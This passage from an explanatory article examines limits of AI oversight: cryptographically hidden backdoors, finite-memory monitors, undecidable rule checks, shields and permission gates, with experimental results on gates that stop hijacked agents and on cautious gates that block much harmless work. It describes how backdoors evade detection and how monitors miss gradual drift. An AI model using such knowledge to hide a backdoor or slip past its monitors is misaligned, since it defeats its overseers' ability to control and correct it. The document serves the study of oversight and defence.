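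One of its methods works on any machine-learning model and hides the backdoor from people who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. It uses digital signatures, which are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without a secret key. Another method hides the backdoor even from people who have the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain algorithms that learn from randomly generated features. In this second method, the trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

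These results rest on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems take too long to solve. An overseer with unlimited computing power could tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Xu's accuracy bound doesn't capture this limit because it allows a monitor any amount of computation. The total variation distance between clean and backdoored models can be high even when every computationally feasible monitor performs near chance.

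The results show that failing to find a backdoor in a finished model can't prove that the model has none. They concern classifiers and a malicious trainer, so they don't show that ordinary training produces such backdoors in AI agents. Supervising the training is a better defence in this case. An overseer would block the method that tampers with the random numbers by supplying those numbers and checking that the trainer had used them.

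### Must every overseer with finite memory miss something?

*Reconstructive Authority Model* (Fernandez, 2026) claims a much broader limit. It states that for any oversight system with finite memory and local observation, some path to a violation is undetectable until it has caused a breach. If this were true, no practical overseer could fully enforce any rule. The paper attributes the proof to a companion paper, *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026).

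The original theorem is much narrower. It concerns an enforcement system that checks each action against fixed rules and outputs 1 if it finds a violation and 0 otherwise. The theorem states that this output doesn't determine whether a sequence of actions fits what the agent was approved to do. For example, an agent approved for mostly reading data might gradually switch to mostly sending messages. If the rules allow each message, the output stays at 0.

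The theorem doesn't assume finite memory or refer to a breach or the time before one. But its proof needs the approval to restrict the sequence as a whole, for example by limiting the share of risky actions. The theorem doesn't state this condition, and without it there are simple counterexamples. If the approval only forbids deleting files, a system that checks every action for deletions can determine A₀ completely.

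The drift in the proof is also visible in the record of actions, though the alarm misses it. Fernandez describes a second monitor that compares how often the agent uses each tool with a sample from the start of its work. This monitor needs little memory and detected each kind of drift in the experiments within 9 to 258 steps. In the simulation that illustrates the theorem, the agent's tools didn't include the two actions that the enforcement system prohibited, so only a limit on delegation could have set off the alarm. The agent never came near that limit.

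*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives a more exact account of what an overseer can enforce. It considers a gate that examines each action before it takes effect and has reliable access to the facts its rules mention. Such a gate can enforce a rule with no misses and no false alarms exactly when every violation shows up within a finite sequence of actions and the gate's memory can recognise which sequences are still allowed. The gate needs only one bit of memory to enforce the rule "send nothing after the user revokes access", which makes this rule a counterexample to the broad claim.

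A monitor with finite memory can't enforce rules that require unlimited counting. Suppose an agent may never send more emails than a manager has approved, and the monitor's memory has 100 possible states. The number of approvals can take 101 values from 0 to 100, so at least two of them must leave the memory in the same state. Say these are 40 and 70. If the agent then sends 41 emails, it breaks the rule in the first case and keeps it in the second, but the monitor must respond the same way in both. More memory lets the monitor count further, but any fixed amount leaves some rule it can't enforce. Many important rules, however, need very little memory.

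### Undecidable questions about visible events

A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. A question can be undecidable even when an overseer observes everything. Ray considers rules that use two counters, which can go up or down and can trigger something when they reach zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so no algorithm can tell, for every such set of rules, whether some sequence of actions would break them.

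A gate can still apply these rules by updating the counters at each step and checking whether the rules allow the next action. The undecidable question is one developers might ask in advance, perhaps to find out whether a rule they have written can ever have an effect. They can avoid the problem by restricting what their rules may contain. Ray describes a class of rules, including spending caps, in which counters only go up and the gate compares them with fixed limits. An algorithm can always answer the question for this class.

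In Xu's coin-flip test, by contrast, the evidence is missing, but it is easy to prove that no monitor can score above 50%. Yin's methods likewise let a computer decide whether a fault in a finite model can stay hidden forever. Ray's question would remain undecidable even with an extra log, and simplifying the rules wouldn't reveal a lost backup.

### Blind spots give no warning

A computer can find blind spots only in the model somebody gives it. If that model leaves out the script's access to the storage machine, the computer may find that the overseer can see every possible fault. Real overseers have the same problem. Mahran points out that a passed test looks the same whether the evaluator was good enough for the task or missed something important. Asking the evaluator about its own blind spots doesn't help, since its answers have the same blind spots.

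A missing fact can sometimes leave a statistical trace. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes an agent's situation by a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is in a protected folder. If the list is complete, earlier events shouldn't help predict what happens next once the current facts and the agent's action are known. When the list left out whether the agent had received confirmation, 4 of the 7 testable combinations of situation and action failed this check. When that fact was included, none of the 15 testable combinations failed.

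Passing the check doesn't prove that the list is complete, because the check covers only the situations and information in the logs. A lost backup affects nothing else until somebody needs it, so the check would still pass if the list left it out.

### Acting safely without knowing the state

An overseer who can't tell which state it is in may still find an action that is safe in all of them. Let K(o) be the set of states that could have produced the records o. The strict rule is

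permit action a only if a is safe in every state s in K(o).

If K(o) includes the true state and the overseer judges each action correctly, no permitted action causes harm, even if the overseer detects nothing.

The idea comes from supervisory control, which studies how to keep a machine within a specification by disabling some of the events it could produce. The aim is to disable as little as possible. Yin traces the version with partial observation to work from 1988, including a paper by Cieslak, Desclaux, Fawaz and Varaiya. A supervisor can track all the states that fit its observations so far and update this set after each new observation. A system with n states may have up to 2ⁿ such sets, so computing them all in advance can be impractical, but updating only the current set is much faster.

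AI researchers call a similar filter between an agent and its surroundings a "shield". *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) explains that classical shields block any action that could later lead to a bad state, even if the probability is tiny. A shield that allows some risk can permit more actions, but it needs to keep a record of what the agent has already done, because whether an action is too risky can depend on that history.

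*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) relaxes the rule for agents whose sensors make mistakes. The sensors' error rates are estimated from limited data, so several beliefs about the true state may be reasonable. The paper's shield permits an action if its probability of being acceptable is at least β under all of those beliefs. In one example, the probability that the system is in state 1 could be from 0.538 to 0.871. An action that is acceptable only in state 1 passes if β is 0.5, but not if β is 0.6.

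### What caution costs in the cleanup example

Suppose again that one cleanup in 1,000 deletes the backup. An overseer who sees only the command can't rule out deletion in any given run, so the strict rule blocks every run. Ray proves more generally that if every kind of record that harmless actions produce could also come from harmful ones, a gate that never misses a harmful action has to block everything.

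Now suppose the overseer reads the script's configuration file first. In 5% of the harmless runs, the file contains an entry that the overseer can't interpret, such as a link to an unknown folder. The overseer must block those runs as well as the harmful ones. (The 5% is invented.)

| What the overseer sees before the run | Lost backups prevented | Harmless runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked per loss prevented |
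|---|---|---|---|
| The command only | 100 | 99,900 | 999 |
| The configuration file, with some unclear entries | 100 | 4,995 | about 50 |
| The configuration file, with every entry clear | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If the overseer sees only the command, blocking is worthwhile if losing a backup is more than 999 times as bad as cancelling a harmless cleanup. The strict rule does not depend on this comparison, so it would block just as many runs if the chance of losing the backup were one in a billion.

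Changing the action may be better than blocking it. If the script runs without permission to delete anything on the storage machine, it can't remove the backup there in either world. Only runs that need to delete old logs from that machine will be incomplete. According to Ray, substituting safer actions doesn't let a gate enforce more rules, but it can reduce lost work.

Blocking can also be dangerous. The employee asked for the cleanup because the server was running out of space. If the database will crash within an hour unless somebody frees up space, both running the script and blocking it could do harm. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports a similar problem with agents avoiding collisions on a shared map. When three agents could see only a short distance among dense obstacles, the shield sometimes had no safe combination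 of moves to offer. In such cases, the overseer has to find more information or accept some risk.

### Permission filters for AI agents

Fernandez applies the idea to AI agents in *Reconstructive Authority Model*. Before each action, a gate checks whether the available information is enough to justify it. If not, the gate halts, defers the action, or grants a narrower permission. But Fernandez holds that some relevant part of the state always stays hidden, so a gate that required complete information would never permit anything. The proposal therefore lets designers declare assumptions about what the gate can't observe, and its protection is only as good as those assumptions.

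Ray measured how much useful work an agent can lose when a cautious gate relies on a fallible language model to judge its actions. Attackers tried to hijack the agent during 949 test episodes. A gate built on a small model reduced successful attacks from 4.7% of episodes to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 25% to 18%. A more permissive gate blocked 12% of calls, and attacks succeeded in 3.2% of episodes, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement on 4.7%. In a paired comparison on 389 tasks, the stricter gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it. Five other attacks succeeded only with the gate, which Ray attributes to the agent behaving differently after a block.

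Baheri and Wei did much better in a simpler setting. Their filter uses logs to estimate what each kind of tool call may do in each situation. It then calculates the risk of irreversible harm using the worst probabilities that the data can't rule out, and forbids calls until that risk is below a chosen limit. They tested it in a simulated file system, using 4,000 logged runs by a careful agent that had never done anything dangerous.

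The filter forbade only 4.2% of the possible combinations of situation and action. Forbidding every combination that appeared fewer than ten times in the logs would also have been safe, but it would have ruled out 80.2%. A filter that relied entirely on the logs gave unseen hazards a probability of zero. It therefore forbade nothing, and an adversarial agent could do harm every time.

They then tested the filter on a scripted agent and six set-ups of small language models, some of them under attack. The filter prevented harm in all 1,050 runs. Without it, one set-up did harm in 84.7% of its runs. The largest model completed the same share of tasks with or without the filter.

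This protection doesn't depend on knowing the agent's disposition, because the calculation assumes that the agent always chooses the most dangerous call the filter permits. It therefore also covers a model with a hidden ability or an undetectable backdoor. The filter still needs access to every fact on its list, and the list has to include everything that affects what a call will do. The filter's designers must also specify every possible result of each call. They can include unlikely results, which only make the filter stricter, but the guarantee fails if they leave out a real one. For example, if they didn't know that the cleanup script could delete the backup, the filter might let it run.
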